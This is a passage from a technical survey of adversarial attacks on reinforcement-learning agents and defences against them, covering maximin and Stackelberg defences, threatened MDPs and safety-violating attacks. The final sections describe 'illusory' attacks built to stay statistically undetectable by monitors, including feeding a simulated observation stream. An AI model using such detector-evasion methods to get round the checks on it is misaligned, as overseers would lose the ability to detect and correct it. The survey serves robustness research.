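As long as the player knows B and the possible transitions, the true state always stays in M.

On a long track of numbered cells where reports can be off by one, a player that receives the report "5" may be in cell 4, 5 or 6. After it steps right, the candidates are 5, 6 and 7. If the next report is "5" again, only 5 and 6 remain. But if the reports are accurate and read "5", "6", "7" as the player keeps stepping right, each new report allows exactly the cells the player already thought possible, so M, the set of possible cells, stays three cells wide.

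The player then chooses its action by the maximin rule,

a = argmax over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. In words, it looks up the worst value of each action over the candidate states and takes the action whose worst value is highest.

Sun and Zheng tested a version with a learned belief in a maze containing gold worth 200 and a bomb. The manipulator could shift the player's reported coordinates by up to 0.5, the length of one move. The full method averaged 176 over ten episodes, compared with −71 for the maximin rule without history and 45.7 for the belief without the maximin rule. The spreads were wide, but the differences are large.

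For games played from pixels, the player instead uses an image-cleaning model trained on genuine screens and treats four cleaned versions of each image as the candidates. When the manipulator could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 grey levels, this player scored 19.7 in Pong, where a smoothness-trained player from 2020 scored −20.8. The method relies on pixel noise producing screens that never occur in the game, so the result does not extend to a manipulator that shows a false screen that could occur in the game. The method is also slow, at 6.6 frames per second compared with 502.

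### The pessimistic learning target

Sun and Zheng use pessimism during learning as well. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the player will recognise the next state s′ and take the best action there. Their tabular algorithm works out which report would do the most damage in s′, finds the action a* that the maximin rule gives for that report, and uses r + γ Q(s′, a*) as the target. This requires access to the true states during training.

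The ordinary target is a contraction, like the equation for G in the previous section, but the pessimistic target is not always one. The player chooses its action based on the worst candidate state, but the value of that action depends on the true state. A change in the worst candidate state can therefore switch the action and make the value jump.

Sun and Zheng give a three-state example in which every action leads to s₂ and the manipulator may report anything, so all three states remain candidates. The table lists two Q-functions.

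| Action | First Q in s₁, s₂, s₃ | Worst | Second Q in s₁, s₂, s₃ | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 12, 11, 3 | 3 | 4, 2, −2 | −2 |
| a₂ | 12, 10, 2 | 2 | 4, 0, −1 | −1 |
| a₃ | 12, 8, 1 | 1 | 4, 1, −3 | −3 |

The two functions differ by at most 10. The maximin rule picks a₁ under the first and a₂ under the second, and in the true state s₂ these actions are worth 11 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the updated functions differ by 10.89. One round of learning has moved them further apart, so repeated rounds are not guaranteed to converge.

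The neural-network version uses a different target, r + γ max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m, a′), which values each action in its worst candidate state. In the example, the gap shrinks to 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. If each next state had a fixed candidate set, the update using this target would be a contraction. But the candidates depend on the history, and therefore on the policy that Q produces, so convergence is not guaranteed here either.

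Sun and Zheng also prove a bound for the tabular case, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. In the long run, the player's value falls short of the best value achievable without attacks by at most Δ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², where Δ is proportional to how far a false observation may be from the true state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier on Δ is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total above 100, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.005.

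### Separating the two uses of pessimism

Pessimistic learning adds no computation after training, whereas the maximin rule requires a search at every decision. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested which of the two protects the player. They trained one Q-function with the pessimistic target and another with the ordinary target, collecting data under attack in both cases. They then tested each with the maximin rule and with the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value in the reported state.

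The first test used a 5 × 5 grid on which the manipulator could report the true cell or an adjacent one. Rewards were −1 for each step, +10 for gold and −10 for a bomb, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. For each of 500 random seeds, the last column uses the lowest return across 22 conditions, one for each of 21 trained manipulators and one with no manipulator.

| Learning target | Test rule | No attack, mean | No attack, median | Worst of 22, mean |
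|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −788 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | 7.09 | −976 |
| Ordinary | Maximin | −732 | −828 | −848 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.45 | 7.44 | −950 |
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7.35 | 7.38 | −969 |

Switching from the greedy to the maximin rule improved the worst return in 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-function and in 76.4% with the ordinary one. Among players that used the maximin rule, the pessimistic target helped in 65.4% of seeds. Training on attacked data with the ordinary target and the greedy rule was hardly better than standard Q-learning.

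Still, a return of −744 means that the player mostly wandered until time ran out. In 268 of the 500 seeds, the fully pessimistic player did worst when nobody attacked it. The track example shows how this can happen, since uncorrupted reports may never narrow the candidate set. On the grid, the set averaged 3.64 cells without an attack and 2.53 under attack. With so many cells near the bomb, the maximin rule made the player so cautious that 69.7% of episodes without an attack hit the time limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell error is too large for such a small map, but they have not tested a larger one.

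In one comparison on the grid, the maximin rule did worse than the greedy rule. When each player faced only manipulators trained against its own way of choosing actions, players with the ordinary Q-function averaged −611 using the maximin rule and −564 using the greedy rule.

A continuous version of the grid gives clearer evidence. The manipulator could shift each reported coordinate by 0.25, half the length of a move, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The figures are averages over five seeds.

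| Learning target | Test rule | No attack | Search for the worst report | Trained manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 2.85 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.42 | −15.44 | −15.05 |
| Ordinary | Maximin | 4.41 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 4.62 | −17.01 | −17.63 |

The maximin rule provides essentially all the protection, and the pessimistic target adds nothing measurable. The history also matters, since in the ten-seed comparison a pessimistic player without it scored −26 against the search, worse than standard Q-learning at −21.

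In CartPole, the player balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues took a standard Q-function and changed only the rule for choosing actions at test time. With the greedy rule, the player averaged 291 steps under random noise and 300 under a search for harmful reports. With the maximin rule, it scored 500 under both without retraining. Additional training with the pessimistic target did not help, giving scores of 484 and 459. The protection also has a narrow range. In a smaller test on the pole sensors, doubling the permitted error reduced the maximin player's score from 500 to 140.

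A maximin decision took 6.8 times as long as a standard one on the tabular grid (0.055 against 0.008 milliseconds), 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid (0.081 against 0.035) and 34 times as long in CartPole (1.14 against 0.034). A more serious obstacle is that all these players computed their candidate sets from the exact rules of the game. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a learned belief in CartPole, the maximin player scored only 132 on average, even with no attack.

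### Is worst-case training too conservative?

Belaire and colleagues argue that a player which maximises its worst-case value gives up too much when nobody attacks. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) makes the same argument and adds that weak attacks are common in practice. Its method, Protected, trains a set of policies in which no policy does at least as well as another against every attack, then adjusts the mix of policies to the manipulator it meets.

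The table gives Belaire and colleagues' scores for two simulated robots, with and without PA-AD. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no defence, and WocaR is a 2022 method that trains on an estimate of worst-case value.

| Player | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, attacked | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,002 | 427 | 5,794 | −388 |
| RADIAL (smoothness) | 5,251 | 3,703 | 4,724 | 3,441 |
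| WocaR (worst case) | 4,594 | 3,895 | 5,220 | 4,148 |
| RAD (regret) | 4,743 | 3,864 | 4,426 | 4,233 |
| A3B (weighted belief) | 5,341 | 4,931 | 5,538 | 4,478 |
| Protected, with adaptation | 6,319 | 5,803 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Protected, without adaptation | 5,019 | 4,480 | 4,777 | 2,331 |

When nobody attacks, WocaR scores 8 to 10% lower than PPO, but the regret-based player loses more on HalfCheetah. The argument against worst-case training is therefore weaker than its critics suggest, at least on these tasks. Protected does best on Walker2d, but only after 800 complete episodes against the manipulator. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot learn from a crash in this way.

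*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning With Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that robustness and ordinary performance may not conflict. It assumes that small changes to the state leave the optimal action unchanged, and proves that a deterministic, memoryless policy is then optimal under attack and agrees with the ordinary optimal policy. On this view, the player's weakness comes from errors in its Q-function, which a manipulator can seek out even if they are rare. Training should therefore reduce the largest error instead of the average one. The player can then keep the greedy rule, which takes little computation.

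The disagreement therefore depends on whether the permitted false observations can make the player confuse two states that require different actions. Faint pixel noise in Pong leaves the ball where it was, so a player that reads the screen correctly loses nothing by being robust. In the ring, the manipulator can make S₁ look like S₂, which requires a different action, so the assumption fails. As in the guessing game, the player may then have to accept a lower guarantee to earn more when the manipulator is honest. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which worst-case training ignores.

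### Testing against known manipulators

A player's guarantee is its return against the worst permitted manipulator, so testing it against any one manipulator gives only an upper bound on that guarantee. A good score is still useful evidence about how the player handles that manipulator and helps compare defences, but a stronger attack can lower the bound. On the tabular grid, the fully pessimistic player averaged −159 against manipulators that were trained to beat it and saw only the true state, and −435 when the manipulators could also see its candidate set.

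A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. In CartPole, one manipulator was trained against the pessimistic player, and in four of five seeds it never ended an episode during training. The reward gave it too little to learn from, so Venkatesh and colleagues rightly do not count the player's scores against it as evidence of robustness.

A guarantee requires a lower bound on the player's return. On the 5 × 5 grid, the exact worst case should be computable. The player's next action depends only on its candidate set after filtering, which never contains more than five cells. The manipulator's MDP therefore has fewer than 4,000 states, each a combination of true cell and candidate set, which is few enough to solve directly. This is infeasible for large neural networks, so researchers try to prove a lower bound instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive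 Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) treats such certificates separately from defences that have only passed empirical tests. A certificate covers every manipulator whose lies stay within a stated limit, including manipulators that nobody has built, but it does not cover lies that exceed the limit.

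## A manipulator with goals of its own

The defences in the previous section guard against a manipulator that wants the player to do as badly as possible. Someone who feeds false prices to a trading program wants only to profit from the program's trades, and may not care whether the program gains or loses. McMahan and colleagues cover both kinds of manipulator by allowing any reward function, and they let the manipulator interfere at four points in each time step.

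### Four points of interference

Let a dagger (†) mark whatever the manipulator has had the chance to change. One time step then runs as follows.

1. *State.* The environment is in state s. The manipulator may move it to s†, and the environment produces an observation o of s†.
2. *Observation.* The manipulator may replace o with o†. The player sees o† and chooses an action a by its policy π.
3. *Action.* The manipulator may replace a with a†. The environment generates a reward r from s† and a†.
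4. *Reward.* The manipulator may replace r with r†, which is what the player receives. The environment then moves to its next state with probability p(s′ | s†, a†).

At each point the manipulator can choose only from a set of permitted changes, which may depend on everything that has happened so far in the step. A channel is closed if the unaltered value is the only one permitted.

Manipulating the reward channel does not change how a memoryless player with a fixed policy behaves. It harms that player only if the reward is valuable in itself, like a payment that the manipulator can divert, as it is for McMahan and colleagues, who count r† as the player's utility. False rewards can do more damage to a player that is still learning from them.

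At the end of the step, the manipulator earns its own reward g, which depends on the state, action and reward after its changes. Two examples from the first section are pure hostility (g = −r†) and making the player follow a target policy (g = 1 whenever the action matches that policy).

### The attack as a planning problem

If the player's policy is fixed, finding the best attack means solving an ordinary MDP, just as it did for false state reports. McMahan and colleagues call this the meta-MDP. Its states record what has happened so far in the current time step: first s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), then (s, o, a, r). The manipulator's move is the value it substitutes. After each move, a known distribution determines what comes next: first the sensor's, then the player's policy, then the reward distribution, then the transition probabilities. The manipulator collects g after its fourth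 move and can then forget the whole step.

As with the half-steps in the second section, the discount must be spread over the moves. Each time step has four moves, so the discount factor per move is γ^(1/4). With a full factor of γ = 0.9 per move, a reward ten time steps away would have a weight of only 0.015 instead of 0.35, and the manipulator would be much too short-sighted. McMahan and colleagues leave out a constant factor of γ^(3/4), which arises because the reward comes on the last move, but this does not affect which attack is best.

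The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem. In a fully observable world with 100 states and 5 actions, without reward attacks, it has at most 100 + 100² + 5 × 100² = 60,100 states. Standard methods solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size, so they can find an optimal attack in polynomial time. A manipulator that knows neither the environment nor the player's policy can learn the attack in a polynomial number of trials by interfering repeatedly with the same player.

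If the manipulator can change rewards, this result requires them to take finitely many values. If the player has memory, the meta-MDP must include the memory's contents, so "polynomial" then means polynomial in the size of the policy written out as a table. If there are 100 possible observations and the player remembers the last three, that table has a million rows.

Splitting the step also helps when the world has too many states to list. The second section's formula for false reports multiplies the player's policy by the transition probabilities. If both are linear functions of features, their product is quadratic, and methods for linear problems no longer apply. In the meta-MDP, each move involves only one of the two, so the problem stays linear.

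*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to systems in which software controls physical equipment. The attacker wants the defender to take a particular action. If false data can trigger that action immediately, the attack is no different from fooling an image classifier. If the attacker controls every action, it needs only the shortest path through the defender's states. Between these extremes, the attacker can influence the defender's actions only some of the time, and it needs a policy for all the states the defender might reach. The discount factor sets how urgently the attacker wants to succeed.

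### Committing to a defence

Preparing for one known attack is risky for a further reason, which McMahan and colleagues point out: a manipulator could lie about its method in order to lure the player into a policy that suits the manipulator. This is why they make the player the Stackelberg leader. If BR(π) is the set of attacks that maximise the manipulator's own reward against a policy π, the player commits to the π that achieves

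max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν),

where V₁ is the player's value. (Later sections take up persuasion, in which the manipulator commits first.)

Physical security works similarly, since an attacker can watch the guards before acting. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) mentions that algorithms based on this model have helped protect airports and ports in Boston, Los Angeles and New York.

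The minimum in the formula breaks ties between attacks that are equally good for the manipulator. In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, the manipulator chooses the one that is worst for the player, and in a *strong* one, it chooses the one that is best for the player. This choice makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because attacks that are equally good for the manipulator are equally bad for the player, but it can make a large difference in other games.

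In the guessing game from the first section, the state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. Suppose the manipulator earns 1 only when the player correctly guesses state 1, and otherwise earns nothing. If the player commits to believing the reports, the manipulator will report state 1 truthfully but has no preference about what to report in state 2. If it also reports state 2 truthfully, the player earns 1, which is the strong Stackelberg value. If it reports "1" instead, the player is right only in state 1 and earns 1/3. A player that expects the worst in state 2 does best by ignoring the reports and guessing 2, so the weak Stackelberg value is 2/3. The outcomes in which the player earns 1 and 2/3 are also Nash equilibria. In the zero-sum version, the strong value, the weak value and the Nash equilibrium value are all 2/3.

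A manipulator is rarely exactly indifferent, but a tiny preference has the same effect. A trusting player gets 1 if the manipulator earns an extra 0.01 for a correct guess in state 2, but only 1/3 if it earns that 0.01 for a wrong guess there.

A best defence in the weak sense may not exist. In Garrido-Merchán's two-by-two game, a fair coin toss earns the leader 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, but only 1.5 if the follower breaks it the other way. If the leader instead chooses its first action with probability 0.49, it removes the tie and earns 3.49. With probability 0.499 it earns 3.499, so it can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without reaching it.

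### Why false observations make defence hard

Finding the best defence, or even one within a fixed margin of the best, is NP-hard once the manipulator can falsify observations. McMahan and colleagues prove this by starting with any POMDP in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s). They turn it into a defence problem in which the player would normally see the state, but the manipulator can show only o(s) when the state is s. The manipulator then has no choice, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless deterministic policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, so the defence problem is too.

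In this construction the manipulator never makes a decision. The problem is hard because the player cannot tell some states apart, and a poor sensor would cause the same difficulty without any manipulation.

If the player always sees the true state and the game has a fixed number of steps, the player can work backwards from the end. With action attacks, it starts at the last step and works out, for each state and each action a, which replacement a† would suit the manipulator best and what the player would then earn. In each state, it picks the action that earns it the most and records what the state is then worth to each side. It repeats this for each earlier step, using the recorded values. Each calculation is a search through a short list, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. In the zero-sum case this gives an optimal defence, and a similar result holds for discounted games without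 a fixed end.

McMahan and colleagues state the finite-horizon result for a manipulator with any reward g, but their argument does not prove it for every g. For example, suppose the manipulator first moves the player to one of two states, L or R. The game ends in R, while in L the player chooses between A and B.

| Outcome | Player earns | Manipulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 0.5 |
| L, then A | 1 | 1 |
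| L, then B | 0 | 0 |

Under backward induction, the player would choose A in L, so the manipulator moves it there and the player earns 1. But if the player commits in advance to choosing B in L, the manipulator prefers R and the player earns 3. Backward induction misses this because it rules out plans that the player would not want to carry out when the time came. It finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side would want to change its plan at any later point. Bošanský and colleagues point out that a leader's commitments may include such threats, for which the leader needs some way to bind itself.

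McMahan and colleagues also argue that the player gains nothing by randomising, because the manipulator sees each action before responding. But the manipulator does not see future actions, so randomising can help. Suppose that half of all games start in L, and that the player does not remember how it got there. A player that always chooses B then earns 1.5 on average. A player that chooses A with probability 0.49 still makes L worth less than 0.5 to the manipulator, and earns 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 3, or about 1.75.

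Finding the best commitment with threats is much harder than working backwards. Bošanský and colleagues list it as NP-hard for turn-based games with chance. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina et al., 2018) shows that this difficulty does not depend on ties being broken in the leader's favour. One can write such games as finite decision processes with state attacks, so a fast exact method for every g is unlikely. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because carrying out a threat to hurt oneself would benefit the opponent.

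Even a zero-sum defence can be hard to compute if the defender has to choose all of it at once. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender chooses a deployment that alters an intruder's transition probabilities, and the intruder then plans the route most likely to reach its target. The intruder's problem is an MDP, but the defender's is strongly NP-hard, and the paper solves it as a mixed-integer linear program.

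### A grid with a safe route

McMahan and colleagues tested their methods on a 10 × 10 grid. The player starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the bottom-right corner. It earns 1 point for entering the goal and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible score is 3. The manipulator is hostile and can act only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and the bottom left.

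| Player and attack | Player's value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal policy, no attack | 3 |
| Same policy, false observations | −100 |
| Same policy, changed states | 0 |
| Same policy, changed actions | −160 |
| Defended policy, strongest attack | 3 |

The ordinary route passes through the top-right area, and after an attack there the player never reaches the goal. The player enters lava five times under false observations and eight times under changed actions, at 20 points per entry. State attacks do the least damage here, although they look like the most powerful of the three. McMahan and colleagues explain that a player moved into lava walks straight out again.

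The defended player takes a route between the two areas. It loses nothing because every route that only goes right and down takes 18 moves, and one of them happens to avoid both the lava and the unmonitored areas. A detour of two moves would have cut the score from 3 to 1, and one of four moves would have left it at 0. The player also knows exactly where the manipulator can act and never goes there, so it never has to decide what to do with a doubtful observation, which is the part of the problem that makes defence NP-hard.

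### Attacks that raise the player's reward

In safe reinforcement learning, the player maximises its reward while keeping a separate expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study a manipulator that falsifies observations to *increase* the player's reward, so g = r.

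A tempting policy is one that earns more than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best safe one. So if false observations make an optimal safe player earn more than usual, they also make it unsafe. The manipulator doesn't need to know anything about the costs to do this, and an operator who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

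Liu and colleagues attacked trained players that controlled simulated robots. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs costs for crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving around a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. The manipulator could shift sensor values by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The last two columns show results for players that trained against this attack.

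| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, attacked | Reward, attacked after training | Cost, attacked after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184 | 552 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0 | 359 | 79 | 242 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 | 679 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 | 281 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 | 364 | 2.4 |
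| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 81 | 129 | 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks, the reward rises while the cost climbs steeply. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward falls sharply, so an operator could notice the attack. The reward probably falls because the manipulator relies on estimates of what each action is worth to an unattacked player, and these become unreliable when the attack continues.

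An attack that lowers the player's reward can also make its behavior safer. One standard method chooses the false observation that changes the player's action the most. It lowered rewards effectively, but it often kept the robots away from risky areas, and in Car-Circle it caused fewer violations than random noise.

Training against the reward-raising attack lowers the costs, but it also lowers the reward when there is no attack, from 561 to 498 in Car-Run and from 707 to 358 in Drone-Circle. The usual form of the smoothness penalty from the previous section was not an adequate substitute for this training. In Car-Circle, a player trained with that penalty still had a cost of 94 under the attack.

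### Forecasting the manipulator instead

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, give the player beliefs about what the manipulator will do, rather than searching for an equilibrium. In their Threatened MDP (TMDP), rewards and transitions depend on the player's action a and a threat action b, which the manipulator chooses at the same time. The player sees the true state s, holds a belief p(b | s) about the threat, and observes b afterwards.

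Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) motivate their approach in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* by noting that equilibrium methods usually assume each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other knows its own, but adversaries in security try to hide this information.

The player learns a value Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions and moves it towards

r + γ max over a′ of Σ_b p(b | s′) Q(s′, a′, b).

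It averages over the possible threats, then takes the action with the best average. For a fixed belief this is a contraction, so the usual convergence argument applies.

In the simplest version, called fictitious play, the player forms its belief by counting past threats. If the player starts with a count of 1 for each of two threats and then sees the first one nine times, it gives that threat a probability of 10/11. A player can also hold several models of the manipulator and weight them by a prior, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes.

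Counting assumes that the manipulator does not reason about the player. Level-k thinking relaxes this assumption. A level-1 player treats the manipulator as a level-0 opponent and counts. A level-2 player assumes that the manipulator is counting too. It estimates what each threat is worth to the manipulator and predicts which one such a manipulator would choose.

Gallego and his co-authors tested the level-1 and level-2 players in the game of Chicken, where each side can yield or press on. If only one side presses on, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both press on, each loses 4. An adaptive learning algorithm exploited the level-1 player, but the level-2 player did better than the algorithm.

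They also used a task with two boxes. The manipulator keeps a running average of the player's choices and puts the reward in the box it expects the player to avoid. Ordinary Q-learning does badly because the rewards move in response to what it learns. A player that understands the manipulator's rule can win every round after the first by alternating between the boxes, because its last choice then always determines which box the average favors, however quickly the manipulator discounts older choices.

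### Planning in the Coin Game

*Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) combines these beliefs with planning. The player counts the opponent's moves and computes values from a model of the game instead of learning them directly from experience. Ružejnikov and Guy tested it in the Coin Game, in which two agents on a 7 × 7 grid compete for two coins. An agent wins by taking both coins, and the game is a draw if each takes one. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Winning gives a reward of 5, and every step subtracts 0.1.

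The table shows results from the last 100 of 40,000 games, averaged over 1,000 runs. The heuristic opponent always heads for the nearest coin and, unlike the planner, has the coin locations from the start.

| Planner's model of the game | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Heuristic | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Learned | Heuristic | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |
| Given | Q-learning | 40.6% | 1.4% | 58.0% |
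| Learned | Q-learning | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |
| Given | TMDP Q-learning | 44.2% | 0.8% | 55.0% |
| Learned | TMDP Q-learning | 38.2% | 1.7% | 60.2% |

The belief works well against a fixed opponent. A planner that knew the heuristic's policy from the start won 18.5% of its games and lost 11.5%, only slightly better than the planner that had to learn it. Learning the rules of the game was much harder. A planner that had to learn them lost to the heuristic more often than it won.

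The results are better evidence for planning than for modelling the opponent. Against the same planner, TMDP Q-learning did slightly worse than Q-learning that ignored its opponent. TMDP Q-learning has to learn a value for every combination of both sides' moves, which takes longer. When the agents could also push each other, the planner with a learned model lost 22.4% of its games to ordinary Q-learning.

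The planner also values the future incorrectly. The 2018 rule averages over threats and then picks the best action. Ružejnikov and Guy instead find the best action for each threat and then average, as if the player would see the next threat before choosing. If the player must guess a coin toss and earns 1 for a correct guess, the correct value is 1/2, but this calculation gives 1. The planner may therefore seek out positions in which it will have to guess. This error also makes it doubtful that the planner that knows everything is the upper limit on performance, as they treat it.

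### What the player has to know

The approaches differ most in the information they demand.

| Approach | What the player must know or observe | What it assumes about the manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case defence | The environment and the permitted changes | Only that it stays within the limits |
| Stackelberg defence for a given g | The same, and g | It sees the player's policy and responds optimally |
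| Threatened MDP with counting | The true state, and each threat afterwards | It changes its behaviour slowly |
| Threatened MDP with level-k reasoning | The same, and the manipulator's rewards | It reasons one level below the player |

A worst-case defence needs no knowledge of g, because its guarantee covers every permitted attack, whatever the motive. Knowing g can still help the player a lot. In the game with L and R, the threat to choose B raises the player's payoff from 1 to 3. But if the manipulator is purely hostile, or never hears of the threat and expects A, it will move the player to L, and the player will get 0 from carrying out the threat. As Garrido-Merchán observes, a player cannot act as leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

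The hard requirement of a Threatened MDP is that the player must see the adversary's action afterwards. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) states this assumption explicitly and also assumes that both sides see each other's rewards. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that attackers' actions often stay hidden in practice. If the adversary falsifies observations, the player would have to learn the truth after each step. It could do so from its score in the guessing game, but in the ring of three states, a player that sees only the reports never finds out which were false, so it cannot count them.

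Even with this information, a manipulator that knows how the player learns can exploit it. Suppose the player in the zero-sum guessing game counts past lies and truths and acts on the estimated probability q of a lie. The player does best to believe the report if q is below 1/3, reverse it if q is above 2/3, and guess 2 otherwise. The manipulator can tell the truth until q drops just below 1/3, lie once while the player believes it, and then tell the truth twice to bring q down again. The player earns 0 in each round with a lie and 2/3 on average in the others, or 4/9 overall. It would have earned 2/3 by ignoring the reports. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of weakness in simulated defences of connected systems, where an attacker that knew the defender's learning algorithm clearly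 outperformed the defender.

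## Attacks that leave the statistics of observations unchanged

Even when each false observation must stay close to the truth, the whole sequence can look absurd. In CartPole, one standard attack makes the cart appear to jump sideways, which no real cart could do. A player that notices can shut down or call for help. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) therefore limits how detectable the attack is, and in principle lets the manipulator show observations that are nowhere near the truth.

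### Measuring detectability

A detector uses a sequence of observations and actions to decide whether an attack is taking place. It can raise a false alarm or miss an attack. Let P be the probability distribution of these sequences without an attack, and Q the distribution with one. If P and Q are identical, the sequence contains no evidence either way, and the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 for every detector.

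The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all sequences x.

The logarithm measures how strongly the sequence x favours "no attack" over "attack", and the divergence is the average of this evidence over sequences generated without an attack. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it adds up over independent rounds. In the guessing game, the report is "1" a third of the time when it is honest and two-thirds of the time when the attacker always lies. The divergence is therefore (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23, per round and about 4.6 over 20 rounds.

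A small KL divergence limits how accurate a detector can be. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, a 2025 work on deceptive agents, uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, by which the detector's two error rates add up to at least ½ e^(−KL). When the divergence is very small, Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter lower bound of 1 − √(KL/2), which is 0.93 for a divergence of 0.01. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also uses KL divergence but warns that it may be a poor measure for short sequences.

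Against a player with a fixed policy, the manipulator chooses its rule ν to

minimise E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] subject to KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε,

where Q depends on ν. With ε = 0 this gives a *perfect* illusory attack, provided that the attack still changes what really happens to the player.

To learn an attack for a positive ε, Franzmeyer and colleagues use dual ascent, which replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty weighted by λ. The manipulator minimises the player's return plus λ times the divergence. After each round of training, they update λ to max(0, λ + η(KL − ε)), where η is a small step size. The weight rises when the divergence exceeds ε, which pushes the manipulator towards less conspicuous attacks, and falls when the divergence is below ε, which lets it do more damage.

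### A perfect attack on the guessing game

Let a be the probability that the manipulator reports "1" in state 1, and b the probability that it reports "1" in state 2. The reports keep their honest frequencies if a/3 + 2b/3 = 1/3, so a = 1 − 2b. A naive player is then right with probability

a/3 + 2(1 − b)/3 = 1 − 4b/3.

Since a cannot be negative, b can be at most 1/2. The most harmful undetectable attack therefore always reports state 1 as "2" and reports state 2 as "1" half the time. The table compares this attack with other rules.

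| Manipulator's rule | Frequency of "1" | Naive player earns | Player that knows the rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Random reports with the honest frequencies | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| Most harmful undetectable attack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always report "2" | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Constant lies | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the most harmful undetectable attack, the report "1" proves that the state is 2, and the report "2" leaves both states equally likely. A player that knows this can still earn its usual 2/3 by always guessing 2. So an attack can be undetectable and still do no more harm to an aware player than a manipulator who always reports "2". With a working detector, the player would also know when the reports are honest, and could earn 1 instead of 2/3 in those rounds. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which concerns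 training, aims to reduce what even an informed player can learn.

The manipulator can do more damage to a naive player by accepting a small risk of detection. If it never reports "1" in state 1 but reports it 60% of the time in state 2, the overall frequency of "1" rises to 40% and the naive player's earnings fall from 0.333 to 0.267. The divergence is only 0.0095 per round, but it adds up to 4.7 over 500 rounds, and someone who counts the reports would probably notice. A fixed limit on the total divergence over the whole sequence therefore allows less divergence per step as episodes get longer.

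### A simulation in place of the world

Over many steps, a manipulator can build a perfect attack by running its own simulation. It picks a false starting state, then draws each observation from the environment's true transition probabilities, given the previous false observation and the player's actual action. The false observations therefore follow one another with the same probabilities as in the real environment. Intruders do something similar when they replace a security camera's feed with recorded footage, although the footage, unlike the simulation, doesn't respond to the viewer's actions.

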